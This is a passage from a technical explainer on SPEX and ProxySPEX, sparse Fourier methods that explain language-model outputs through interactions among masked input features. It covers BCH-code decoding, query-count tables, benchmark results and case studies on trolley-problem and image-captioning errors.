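| s ≥ n^12 non-zero coefficients | one random set for all functions | no | exact recovery | s · log s · log(2^n/s) | Błasiok and colleagues |
| degree d | adaptive | no | within ε on every mask | n^d | van Doornmalen and colleagues |
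| degree d | adaptive | yes | within ε on every mask | n^(d+1) · σ²/ε² | van Doornmalen and colleagues |
| s ≤ n non-zero coefficients | adaptive | no | within ε on every mask | s · n / log(2s) | van Doornmalen and colleagues |
| s ≤ n non-zero coefficients | adaptive | yes | within ε on every mask | n · s² · σ²/ε² | van Doornmalen and colleagues |

Van Doornmalen and colleagues match their lower bounds for noisy queries with algorithms that choose every mask in advance. For a given degree and noise level, adaptive querying can therefore reduce the worst-case query count by at most a constant factor. They leave open whether adaptivity helps for more natural classes of functions.

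The noisy rates matter when f is a probability that the experimenter estimates by sampling the model's answers. They do not apply to a deterministic model. If each query returns one sampled answer, coded as 0 or 1, σ can be as large as 0.5. With 100 features, 30 non-zero coefficients and ε = 0.1, the noisy formula gives 2.25 million queries and the noiseless one about 3,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

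### The break-even point for SPEX

The query counts that Kang and colleagues list for SPEX show when sparse recovery starts to need fewer queries than enumerating feature subsets. The table uses their largest design, with 256 bins per group.

| Features | All masks | Subsets of at most five features | SPEX queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 638 | 16,128 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1,586 | 21,504 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 3,473 | 21,504 |
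| 15 | 32,768 | 4,944 | 21,504 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21,700 | 21,504 |
| 36 | 6.9 × 10^10 | 443,704 | 21,504 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 79,375,496 | 31,488 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^301 | 8.3 × 10^12 | 43,008 |

With up to 14 features, the SPEX design has more queries than there are possible masks, so many of its queries must be repeats. Running each distinct mask only once would reduce the number of queries. If the 21,504 masks were independent random draws, they would include about 12,000 of the 16,384 possible masks for 14 features. An experimenter prepared to run 12,000 masks might as well run the rest and compute the whole spectrum exactly. With 15 features, the full transform takes about one and a half times as many queries as the SPEX design and still requires no assumptions.

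With 64 bins per group, SPEX uses fewer queries than there are masks when there are at least 13 features. With 16 bins, this minimum drops to 10 features. However, fewer bins can separate fewer coefficients. Under the ideal conditions of density evolution, three groups can recover at most about 2.455 times as many coefficients as there are bins in one group. This limit is about 39 coefficients with 16 bins, 157 with 64 and 628 with 256.

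The break-even point is higher when SPEX is compared with regression. With up to 19 features, SPEX uses more queries than there are subsets of at most five features, so ordinary least squares could estimate every such subset's coefficient from the same number of random masks, without assuming sparsity. With close to 19 features, the estimates would be very sensitive to any larger subsets that the regression leaves out.

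LASSO extends the range much further. For 36 features, the signs for 443,704 subsets and 21,504 masks fit into 1.2 gigabytes at one bit each. For 100 features and 628 coefficients, the rough constant of 1.9 gives about 21,700 queries for LASSO, compared with 31,488 for SPEX. The constant comes from exactly sparse functions of pairs, so the comparison shows only that the counts are similar. With interactions of up to five features, SPEX's clear advantage over LASSO therefore begins somewhere between 100 and 1,000 features, where computation becomes the obstacle for LASSO. Kang and colleagues suggest refining SPEX so that n and d determine whether it solves the LASSO problem directly.

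## SPEX: error-correcting codes as masking patterns

SPRIGHT failed on every problem Kang and colleagues tested it on, so they kept its overall plan and changed most of its parts. Their algorithm, SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer), still hashes coefficients into bins, uses shifts to flip their signs, and subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other bins. Unlike SPRIGHT, it uses shifts suited to small subsets, decodes using the sizes of a bin's values as well as their signs, and can revise an estimate after subtracting it. Kang and colleagues do not test these changes one at a time, so it is unclear which matter most.

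### The three groups of masks

SPEX uses three groups of masks. Each group has its own matrix of random bits, which defines a hash that spreads small subsets evenly over 2^b bins. The algorithm queries the model with each group's 2^b masks, once unshifted and once with each of p shifts. All three groups use the same shifts, so the total is 3(p + 1) · 2^b queries, less any repeated masks.

Kang and colleagues set b to 8 in their main experiments, which gives 256 bins per group. They chose three groups based on the SPRIGHT analysis, although it assumes uniformly random subsets. For a long input, the masks almost never include the unmasked version, so SPEX explains the model's output on the full input only through the surrogate.

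### How an error-correcting code works

To send an n-bit message through an unreliable channel, a sender can add p parity bits. Each parity bit records whether a chosen subset of the message bits contains an odd number of 1s. The message and its parity bits together form a codeword. If some bits arrive wrong, the receiver looks for the codeword that differs from the received bits in the fewest positions.

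This works if the codewords are far enough apart. If any two of them differ in at least 2t + 1 positions, then a word with at most t errors is closer to the right codeword than to any other, and the code can correct t errors. (The SPEX paper reverses this relation and gives t as twice the minimum distance plus one.)

Bose and Ray-Chaudhuri, and independently Hocquenghem, invented BCH codes around 1960. With these codes, the designer can choose t. Codewords have 2^m − 1 bits for some whole number m, and at most m · t of these are parity bits. With m = 4 and t = 2, for instance, a codeword has 15 bits, of which seven are the message and eight are parity bits. Each message bit that equals 1 contributes a fixed pattern:

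| Message bit | Contribution to the parity bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11101000 |
| 2 | 01110100 |
| 3 | 00111010 |
| 4 | 00011101 |
| 5 | 11100110 |
| 6 | 01110011 |
| 7 | 11010001 |

To encode a message, the sender takes the pattern for each bit that is 1 and adds these patterns modulo 2. The first two bits of the message 1100000 are 1s, so its parity bits are 11101000 + 01110100 = 10011100.

### A subset as a message

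In SPEX, the message is the subset, written as a string of n bits with a 1 for each member. Each shift flips some of the features, and a coefficient changes sign if its subset contains an odd number of the flipped features. Whether the sign changes therefore gives one parity bit of the subset. SPEX takes its shifts from the columns of a table like the one above. In the example, the first column has 1s in rows 1, 5 and 7, so the first shift flips features 1, 5 and 7. For a singleton, the eight shifts together give the eight parity bits of its subset.

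On their conference poster, Kang and colleagues compare each bin to a noisy radio message. The message is the parity bits of the large coefficient's subset, sent as plus and minus signs, and the noise is the small coefficients in the same bin.

An ordinary receiver gets both the message bits and the parity bits, but SPEX has only the parity bits, so it fills in the message with zeros. For a small subset, few of these zeros are wrong, because only the subset's members should be 1s. Each member counts as one error, which the decoder corrects along with any wrong signs. For the subset {1,2}, the decoder receives 0000000 followed by 10011100. This differs from the true codeword in two positions, which a code with t = 2 can correct.

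Kang and colleagues call this a joint source-channel code because the same parity bits compress the subset and protect it from noise. With seven features, the code saves no shifts, since shifting one feature at a time would take only seven. With 96 features and t = 5, the BCH design needs 40 shifts instead of 96.

They describe this use of BCH codes as new, but an appendix to *Efficiently Computing Sparse Fourier Transforms of q-ary Functions*, by some of the same researchers, had already proposed BCH parity checks as shifts for finding subsets of at most t features. SPEX extends the code with p positions for the signs, so the decoder can also correct wrong signs.

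### The decoding lemma

SPEX divides each of a bin's shifted values by the unshifted one and reads a negative ratio as a 1. Suppose the bin's large coefficient belongs to a subset S, and e of the p signs are wrong. The word that SPEX passes to the decoder then differs from the codeword of S in |S| + e positions. The decoder therefore recovers S whenever

|S| + e ≤ t

Kang and colleagues use t = 5 because most of the subsets they find have fewer than five features. The decoder can then recover a single feature despite up to four wrong signs and a pair despite up to three, but it can recover a subset of five features only if every sign is right.

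In the seven-feature example, t is 2, so the pair {1,2} can't tolerate any wrong signs. If the third sign is wrong, the parity bits become 10111100. No codeword is within two positions of the resulting word, so the decoder reports failure. If the first sign is wrong, the parity bits become 00011100, only one bit away from those of {4}. The decoder counts one missing member and one wrong sign, and wrongly returns {4}.

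The unshifted value is a weak point because every ratio depends on it. If the background reverses that value's sign, all p ratios change sign, and no realistic t can correct that many errors. This happens in about 2 percent of bins when the background is roughly normal with a standard deviation half the size of the coefficient. The other two groups may still find the subset.

### Finding the errors by algebra

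A 96-bit message has 2^96 possible values, so a decoder can't compare the received word with every codeword. BCH codes avoid this search by labeling each position with a different non-zero element of a finite field, a number system with 2^m elements that allows addition, multiplication and division. From the received word, the decoder can compute the sum of the wrong positions' labels, the sum of their squares, and so on up to the sum of their 2t-th powers.

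If one position is wrong and its label is X, these sums are X, X², X³ and so on, each X times the previous one. If two positions are wrong, with labels X and Y, each sum is (X + Y) times the previous sum minus XY times the sum before that. In general, there is a rule for computing each sum from as many preceding sums as there are errors. The Berlekamp-Massey algorithm finds the shortest such rule, and the Chien search then checks every position's label against it.

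The power sums also explain the number of shifts. In these fields, the square of a sum equals the sum of the squares, so the decoder can get every even power sum by squaring an earlier one. Only the t odd power sums add information, and each is m bits long, so there are at most m · t parity bits, or 40 for m = 8 and t = 5.

According to Error Correction Zoo, an online catalog of codes, the running time of Berlekamp-Massey grows as the square of the codeword length, while that of the older Peterson decoder grows as the cube. Kang and colleagues put the number of operations needed to decode one bin at about t times the codeword length, plus t².

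### Soft decoding

Hard decoding treats a ratio of −0.1 the same as a ratio of −1.1, though the first is much more likely to have the wrong sign. Soft decoding uses this information. Suppose the subset is {1,2} and the eight ratios are

−1.1, 0.9, −0.1, −0.8, −1.2, −0.9, 1.0, 0.8

The third ratio should be positive. Hard decoding reads the bits as 10111100 and fails, as above. Kang and colleagues use Chase decoding, a soft method that tries several versions of the signs in order of likelihood and stops at the first one that decodes. The third ratio is closest to zero, so the next most likely version flips the third bit. This gives 10011100, which decodes to {1,2}.

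Ranking the versions by likelihood normally requires a model of the noise, but Kang and colleagues instead treat ratios farther from zero as more reliable. This would be exactly right if the errors in the ratios were Gaussian with equal variance and the unshifted value were accurate. They note that other soft decoders perform about as well with much less computation.

The open-source library shapiq, which includes SPEX, defaults to soft decoding and t = 5. Its documentation calls t a soft limit and warns that SPEX may return interactions of any degree. But both decoders in the paper start with all message bits at zero and correct at most t positions, so neither can return a subset of more than t features.

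### Two checks on each answer

A decoder can return the wrong subset, as it did with {4}, so SPEX checks each answer. It first hashes the decoded subset and rejects it if it belongs in a different bin. {4} would pass in place of {1,2} only if the two shared a hash, which has probability 1/256 with b = 8.

This check works well because random signs seldom decode to anything. For 96 features and 40 shifts, there are about 374 million ways to place at most five errors in the 136 positions, and 40 signs can form 1.1 trillion patterns. Hard decoding therefore succeeds on about one random pattern in 2,900, and the hash check removes nearly all of those. Soft decoding makes more attempts per bin, so it produces more false answers.

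SPEX also requires the bin's values to have a correlation above 0.9 with the pattern of signs that the decoded subset should produce. With the ordinary normalized correlation, which is 1 for a noiseless singleton, the eight ratios above give 0.91 for {1,2}, which barely passes. If two equally large coefficients share a bin and their signs agree under half of the shifts, each has a correlation of only 0.71, so SPEX leaves the bin for later.

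To pass the threshold, a coefficient must be about twice as large as the typical background in its bin. In the earlier 96-feature example, the large coefficients were 0.119 and the background in each of 64 bins was about 0.04. A large coefficient scores about 0.95 there and passes, but one a third as large scores 0.71 and fails, even if its subset decodes correctly. With 256 bins, the background falls to 0.02 and the weaker coefficient scores 0.89, which is about at the threshold. More bins therefore help SPEX find weaker interactions as well as separate strong ones.

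A correlation does not depend on the overall scale of the values, so SPEX, unlike SPRIGHT, doesn't need the noise level in advance.

### Message passing instead of exact peeling

Once a subset passes, SPEX estimates its coefficient by multiplying each shifted value by the sign it should have and averaging the results. In the example, the eight corrected ratios average 0.825, so if the bin's unshifted value is 0.16, the estimate is 0.132. If the background consists of small coefficients with unrelated signs, averaging over 40 shifts reduces its effect on the estimate by a factor of about six. SparseFHT uses only the unshifted value.

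The algorithm then runs in rounds:

1. Decode the bins and keep the subsets that pass.
2. For each subset, average the estimates from all the bins that returned it in this round.
3. Add this average to the subset's coefficient, and subtract it, with the right sign for each shift, from the subset's bin in all three groups.
4. Decode the changed bins again, and stop when no bin yields anything more.

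(The paper's pseudocode sums the estimates in step 2, but its text says average, which must be what is meant. Three correct estimates would otherwise triple the coefficient.)

Exact peeling never revises a value after estimating it, so any error in the estimate stays in the other bins. In SPEX, a later round can find the same subset again in what remains after subtraction and correct the estimate. For example, if the first estimate is 0.132 and the true value is 0.12, subtracting the estimate leaves about −0.012 in a bin with little else in it, which SPEX can decode and add to the estimate. The correction has to pass both checks, so SPEX corrects an error only if it stands out from the background.

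The result is a list of subsets with their coefficients, which together form the surrogate. The poster illustrates such a list for "Her acting never fails to impress":

| Subset | Coefficient on the poster |
|---|---|
| never | −0.45 |
| fails | −0.61 |
| to | −0.01 |
| impress | 0.37 |
| never, fails | 0.70 |
| never, impress | −0.53 |
| never, fails, impress | 0.97 |

These numbers make sense if a kept word counts as +1 and a removed word as −1, the reverse of the convention used here. The terms then add up to 0.44 for the full sentence and −0.94 without "never", so removing that word makes the score negative. According to PyPI's *Spectral Explainer* page, the software can convert the coefficients into several other interaction scores without running the model again.

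### The number of queries

The number of shifts depends on the shortest BCH code with at least n message bits. SPEX ignores any message bits beyond the number of features. For 93 to 215 features and t = 5, the code has 255 bits, of which 40 are parity bits. With b = 8, the total is 3 × 41 × 256 = 31,488 queries. The following table lists the query counts from the SPEX paper and the code that produces each one.

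| Features | Bits in a codeword | Shifts | Queries, b = 4 | Queries, b = 6 | Queries, b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 31 | 20 | 1,008 | 4,032 | 16,128 |
| 12–36 | 63 | 27 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
| 37–92 | 127 | 35 | 1,728 | 6,912 | 27,648 |
| 93–215 | 255 | 40 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 216–466 | 511 | 45 | 2,208 | 8,832 | 35,328 |
| 467–973 | 1,023 | 50 | 2,448 | 9,792 | 39,168 |
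| 974–1,992 | 2,047 | 55 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

Doubling the number of features adds about five shifts, because m increases by one and t is 5. Going from 100 to 1,000 features raises the query count by only 37 percent. With single-feature shifts, 1,000 features would take 768,768 queries at b = 8, about 18 times as many as SPEX uses. For 12 to 26 features, the BCH design uses more shifts than there are features, and the extra shifts only help correct wrong signs.

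The number of bins affects the query count much more than the allowed subset size or number of wrong signs does. Each increase of b by one doubles the number of queries, so b = 8 needs 16 times as many as b = 4. By comparison, raising t from 5 to 6 for 100 features adds eight shifts, which brings the total at b = 8 from 31,488 to 37,632 queries.

SPEX fixes all its masks before the first query, so all the model runs can happen in parallel. If each query took 1.7 seconds, 43,008 queries would take about 20 hours on one processor and 12 minutes on a hundred, though the total computation would be the same. Butler and colleagues, who include most of the SPEX team, later acknowledged that tens of thousands of runs can be prohibitive for large models. The SPEX paper suggests choosing masks adaptively, after seeing some of the outputs, to reduce the number of queries.

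### The running time

The rest of the computation is small. Ignoring the constant factor for the three groups, there are about p · 2^b masks of n bits each, so generating them takes about n · p · 2^b steps. The small transforms take about b · p · 2^b steps, which is no more than generating the masks takes, because b ≤ n.

Each of the 2^b bins in a group then needs decoding, which takes about n · t steps when t is small and the codeword is not much longer than n. Working out the signs the decoded subset should produce takes n · p steps, and checking its hash takes n · b. Since p is about t · log n, the total for all the bins is about

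2^b · n · (t · log n + b)

To express this in terms of the spectrum, let the number of bins grow in proportion to the sparsity s, and t in proportion to the degree d. There are at most about n^d subsets of up to d features, so log s and b are both at most about d · log n. (The paper writes s instead of log s here, which must be a misprint.) The running time is therefore about s · d · n · log n, or s · d · n if we ignore logarithmic factors.

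For 1,000 features and b = 8, SPEX must generate about 43 million mask bits. An ordinary computer does this in a fraction of a second, so nearly all the time is spent running the model.

### The missing guarantee

The decoding lemma covers a single bin and assumes that few of its signs are wrong, without establishing how often this is true. A guarantee for the whole algorithm would also require showing that enough bins contain one dominant coefficient, and that errors do not build up as SPEX subtracts its estimates. Kang and colleagues leave this analysis to future work.

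Their poster suggests analyzing the message passing with density evolution, but the independence this method usually assumes does not hold for small, overlapping subsets. The same difficulty arose in the earlier paper on q-ary functions. Its BCH shifts worked well in practice with random hash matrices and functions of bounded degree, but the lack of independence among the hashes prevented a rigorous proof.

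Even without a theorem, an experimenter can test a finished surrogate on new masks. Kang and colleagues do this with 10,000 random masks per input. A surrogate that predicts those outputs well is faithful whether or not the theory covers it, but its list of subsets may still be wrong. *The Query Channel* (2026), which studies the limits of masking-based explanations, uses a stricter standard, under which an explanation fails if its list of influential features differs at all from the true one.

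## What SPEX found on language and vision models

No theorem supports SPEX, so the evidence for it is experimental. Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, then used it to examine one model's wrong answer to a puzzle and another's description of a photograph.

### Models, data and query budget

Of the 160 film reviews, 152 come from IMDb and eight from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Each word is a feature. Kang and colleagues sorted the reviews by length into eight groups of 20, from 8–15 words up to 1,024–2,047. The model is DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and f is its logit for the positive class. The version they used, *distilbert-base-finetuned-sentiment*, is 91 percent accurate, according to its model card.

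Kang and colleagues took 100 examples each from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features are the sentences of those articles. DROP questions require adding, counting or sorting facts in a passage, and the features are the passage's words. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, answered the questions, and f is the average log-probability per token of its original answer.

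For each input, every method learned from the same number of masks, between 16,128 and 43,008. The scores below are R² on the 10,000 random test masks, averaged over the inputs in each group.

The numbers below come from the February 2025 preprint. The version that Kang and colleagues published at the ICML conference that July has the same abstract and is two pages longer. Their conference poster shows the same gains as the preprint on reviews and HotpotQA.

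### Faithfulness on random masks

In the table, "pairwise regression" is second-order Faith-Banzhaf, which fits a term for each feature and each pair of features. A dash means Kang and colleagues did not run it at that length. The last column gives the average number of coefficients in the SPEX surrogate.

| Data | Features | SPEX | Pairwise regression | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP | SPEX coefficients |
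|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 370 |
| | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 209 |
| | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 150 |
| | 64–127 | 0.87 | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 | 118 |
| | 128–255 | 0.82 | – | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 | 114 |
| | 256–511 | 0.76 | – | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 | 100 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.73 | – | 0.61 | 0.61 | −4.78 | 86 |
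| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | – | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 | 82 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 77 |
| | 64–127 | 0.51 | – | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 56 |
| | 128–255 | 0.67 | – | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 59 |
| | 256–511 | 0.48 | – | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 | 57 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | – | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 | 36 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 108 |
| | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 96 |
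| | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 79 |
| | 64–127 | 0.63 | – | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | 73 |

SPEX beat all three marginal methods in every group. On the longest reviews it reached 0.71 with about 82 coefficients, while LIME reached 0.59. The Banzhaf surrogate also stopped at 0.59, although it has a term for each of more than a thousand words. The "up to 20%" improvement in the paper's abstract refers to differences of roughly 0.2 in R². (The paper's chart puts the gains on reviews of 64 words or more at 0.09 to 0.19, while its table gives 0.12 to 0.21.)

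SHAP's negative scores mean that its surrogate predicted the outputs worse than a constant would. This is a weak criticism of SHAP, because its values are designed to add up to the output on the full input, and its fit gives most weight to masks that keep or remove nearly everything, so we shouldn't expect it to predict the output well when half the words are missing. LIME and Banzhaf values are fairer comparisons.

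Those two methods score about the same because both approximate the best additive surrogate. By Parseval's identity, that surrogate's R² is the share of the variance due to single features. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, single words account for about 68 percent of the variance, and SPEX's score of 0.93 implies that interactions account for at least another 25 percent. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, single sentences account for only 38 percent, so explaining Llama's answers one sentence at a time would miss most of how its output changes when sentences are masked.

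SPEX may find fewer coefficients in longer reviews because it misses the weak ones, so the falling count does not show that longer reviews have simpler spectra. With an R² of 0.71, the recovered coefficients leave about 29 percent of the variance unexplained. Spread over 256 bins, this remainder typically contributes √(0.29/256) ≈ 0.034 standard deviations of f to each bin. A coefficient has to be about twice that size to pass the correlation check, so SPEX can only detect subsets that each explain at least around half a percent of the variance. A long review may have hundreds of subsets that explain less.

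The longest reviews may not test whether SPEX can find interactions across the full text. DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens by default, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, and a review of 1,024 words has at least 1,024 tokens. The preprint does not explain how Kang and colleagues handled such reviews. If the software truncated them, the words after roughly the first 500 had no effect on f, and SPEX was searching for interactions among the first 500 words with many irrelevant features added. DROP is better evidence at this scale, because Llama can read much longer texts. On DROP passages of 512 to 1,023 words, SPEX scored 0.55 and the best marginal method scored 0.48.

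### How much SPEX gains over regression

With 32 to 63 features, pairwise regression scored close to SPEX wherever Kang and colleagues ran it. SPEX scored higher on reviews (0.93 to 0.90) and DROP (0.58 to 0.53), but lower on HotpotQA (0.57 to 0.59). With 16 to 31 features, they could also fit a third-order regression, which includes triples, and it beat SPEX on both reviews (0.98 to 0.97) and HotpotQA (0.72 to 0.67).

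SPEX's surrogates are much shorter, though. Pairwise regression on 32 to 63 features has between 529 and 2,017 terms, while SPEX used an average of 150 on the reviews and 79 on HotpotQA. Matching the regression's accuracy with far fewer terms makes the explanation easier to read. LASSO on parity functions also gives short lists, but Kang and colleagues do not report its scores, so it is unclear how much of this advantage SPEX would have over LASSO.

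SPEX's large gains are thus over marginal methods, on inputs so long that Kang and colleagues considered enumerating interactions infeasible. On the reviews, the time needed to compute the interaction indices rose steeply with input length, while SPEX's computing time stayed nearly flat. On DROP and HotpotQA, another interaction index, Shapley-Taylor, generally failed to finish within 30 minutes.

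But better software could have extended the comparison. With 127 features, the experiment had almost four masks for each of the 8,129 subsets of at most two features, so ordinary regression on pairs was possible throughout the groups with 64 to 127 features. On reviews, SPEX's lead over the marginal methods looks most impressive in these groups, but it is unknown how much of that lead comes from avoiding enumeration and how much from merely including pairs. With 1,024 features, there are over half a million pairs, so a regression with 43,008 masks would also have to assume sparsity.

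Kang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with fewer masks. For inputs of 16 to 31 features, they used 5,376 and 1,344 masks instead of 21,504. SPEX often still outperformed the additive and pairwise surrogates.

### Why the shortest inputs say little

SPEX scores 1.00 on reviews of 8 to 15 words, but the query budget is large enough to cover every possible mask for up to 14 features. Most of the test masks had therefore probably appeared among the training masks, so the score mainly measures how well SPEX reproduces outputs it has already used. These surrogates also aren't sparse, since they contain an average of 37 percent of all possible coefficients.

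SPEX scored 0.87 on the shortest HotpotQA inputs, below the exact 1 that the full transform would score on inputs of up to 14 features. Fourth-order regression scored 0.84 on them, so roughly 16 percent of the variance appears to come from subsets of five or more sentences, and SPEX missed most of that variance too.

### Removing the most influential features

Users often want to know which few words or sentences of the full input matter most, which R² does not measure. Kang and colleagues tested this by using each surrogate to choose r features whose joint removal should change the output most. They then removed those features, ran the model and computed

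Rem(r) = |f(full input) − f(input without the r features)| / |f(full input)|

for r from 3 to 7. This is a demanding test for SPEX. Its masks for a 60-word review typically remove about 30 words, so predicting the effect of removing five means extrapolating.

On reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX did about as well as the pairwise indices. On DROP and HotpotQA inputs of the same length, it did better than every other method. With 64 to 127 features, it beat the marginal methods, the only ones available for comparison, on all three datasets. The question-answering result is encouraging because SPEX does not optimize for removal.

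The sizes of the changes are harder to interpret. On reviews, removing a few words changed the logit by an amount comparable to the logit itself, which can be enough to reverse the classification. On DROP, the changes were about 1 percent of the original score, and on HotpotQA about half a percent. These changes seem very small for removing sentences that an answer depends on, and the preprint does not discuss this. The measure also divides by f on the full input, so a review with a logit close to zero can dominate an average.

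### Recovering the sentences people labeled

In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took each method's ten most important interactions and computed the fraction of sentences in each interaction that the annotators had marked. The recovery rate is the average of these ten fractions.

If the annotators marked sentences 1 and 2, the subset {1,2} scores 1, {1,2,3} scores 2/3 and {3} scores 0. The subset {1} also scores 1, so discovering that the two sentences work together earns no extra credit. Only three subsets can score 1 in this case, and no other subset can score more than 2/3, so the highest possible recovery rate is about 77 percent.

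SPEX beat the third-order Faith indices by 8.8 percentage points with 1,344 masks, 9.2 with 5,376 and 6.2 with 21,504. Its best rate was only around 30 percent, and it was already close to that with 1,344 masks. Kang and colleagues left marginal methods out of this comparison, although a method that ranked the right sentences individually would also have been given credit.

Kang and colleagues' most striking example has 128 sentences. The question asks on which day a magazine comes out, identifying it only as the one that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award in 2017. One sentence links Rainsford to *TV Choice*, and two others describe the magazine and say that it goes on sale on Tuesdays. Annotators had marked these three sentences, and SPEX ranked them as the most important three-sentence interaction. The case is persuasive because the answer plainly requires combining facts,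 though it is only one example, and they selected it.

Agreement with annotators is an indirect test of an explanation, because the labels record what a person needs to answer the question, while SPEX is supposed to report what affected the model. If Llama had learned in training when *TV Choice* comes out, a correct explanation could omit a labeled sentence and would lose points for it. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, raise the related objection that the annotations are a flat set, so they are a poor match for interactions, which describe particular sentences acting together. The criticism carries some weight because Yu is one of SPEX's authors. Another SPEX author, Butler, lists the reliance on human validation as a limitation of this kind of work in *Scalable Attribution and Selection for Machine Learning via Spectral Methods*.

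### The altered trolley problem

In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. Kang and colleagues changed the story so that the trolley is heading away from the people and pulling the lever may cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model must say whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever. The answer is obviously "True", but GPT-4o mini, a closed model from OpenAI, answered "False" 92.1 percent of the time.

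SHAP gave the most negative scores, which indicate the strongest push toward the wrong answer, to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". These words are typical of the original problem, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to it.

This is a good hypothesis, and a list of single words would not have suggested it as clearly, but the coefficient does not establish it. The coefficient is an average over random deletions of the rest of the story, so it does not measure the effect of changing those four words in the complete puzzle. It also does not show what the model memorized in training. It is also unclear whether random masks are a fair test, since many of them delete "away", the word that makes the puzzle easy.

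An experimenter could test whether familiar wording causes the error by rewriting the story with a shopping cart and a button, keeping its logic the same. If it does, accuracy should rise. Kang and colleagues do not report such a test on GPT-4o mini. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline built around this kind of check, which finds unexpected behavior in language models and explains it by editing prompts and observing the results.

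Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same puzzle correctly in only 11.8 percent of 1,000 trials. SPEX gave negative coefficients to many single words in the final sentence, which is about physical strain, and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". This is surprising because the sentence gives a further reason not to pull the lever. When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 percent.

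The deletion confirms that the sentence hurts the model's performance, which makes this the best-supported finding of the case studies. But the sentence is not the main problem, since the model still failed in almost four out of five trials without it. The test also cannot show whether the three-word interaction mattered, because it removed the whole sentence. Deleting only those three words, or a different sentence, would have helped to answer that question.

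Some of the other output is hard to use. SPEX also reported a strong negative interaction between "trolley" and the first word of the story, "A", with no obvious explanation. Sanchez and Yu note that researchers struggle to interpret such combinations of words. They grade methods on five levels of evidence and rate SPEX "unaddressed" on the highest, which requires that an explanation lead to an intervention with a confirmed benefit.

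### The dog and the basketball

In the last case study, Kang and colleagues divided a photograph into a grid of 48 patches and blurred random subsets of them. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, had described the original as "A dog playing with a basketball." The value function is the log-probability the model assigns to that sentence for each blurred version.

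SHAP marked the patches with the dog and the ball as important. SPEX also found positive interactions between the two, so showing both raised the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the model understands the relation between the dog and the ball as well as recognizing each object. The interaction is consistent with that, but it could also come from a simpler mechanism, in which "playing with" becomes likely whenever a dog and a ball appear in the same picture, whatever the dog is doing. Blurring patches cannot distinguish these explanations, because no mask shows both objects in a different relation. A photograph of the same dog asleep beside the ball could help distinguish them. If the model still gave "playing" a high probability, the interaction would reflect the presence of the two objects rather than an understanding of the scene.

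SPEX also found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, which Kang and colleagues interpret as redundancy. Once one part of the dog is visible, a second part raises the probability of the answer by less than it would alone. Redundancy is a safer interpretation because it goes little beyond this measurement.

SHAP and SPEX both highlight the dog and the ball, but their agreement is only weak evidence for either method. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares several marginal methods on features inside a language model. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but agreed poorly with the effects of removing or amplifying the features. SPEX does use real interventions, because every query runs the model on an altered input. However, its coefficients average over thousands of these interventions, and masking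 may not be able to produce the change a user cares about.

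## ProxySPEX: fitting boosted trees first and reading the coefficients from them

Butler, Kang and colleagues, who developed SPEX, have since tested its explanation of GPT-4o mini's error on the altered trolley problem (*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, 2026). They report that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. But when they used synonyms for all the words in SPEX's four-word interaction ("pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley"), the failure rate fell from 92 percent to almost zero. This is much better evidence than the coefficient alone, although they do not say whether replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would have worked as well.

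Butler and colleagues designed ProxySPEX to find such interactions with about a tenth as many queries as SPEX. It runs the model on random masks, fits decision trees to the outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients.

### Large coefficients tend to come with their subsets

ProxySPEX relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues call hierarchy: if a subset has a large coefficient, its own subsets usually do too. To measure this, they list the k largest coefficients. For each subset S on the list, they remove one member at a time and check whether what remains is also on the list. The direct subset rate is the average result:

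direct subset rate = (1/k) · Σ_S (share of members i for which S without i is on the list)

Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {never}, {fails} and {never, impress}. The empty set has no members to remove and counts as 1. {never} and {fails} also count as 1, because removing their only member leaves the empty set, which is on the list. Removing one word from {never, impress} leaves either {never} or {impress}, and only {never} is on the list, so the pair counts as 1/2. The rate is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

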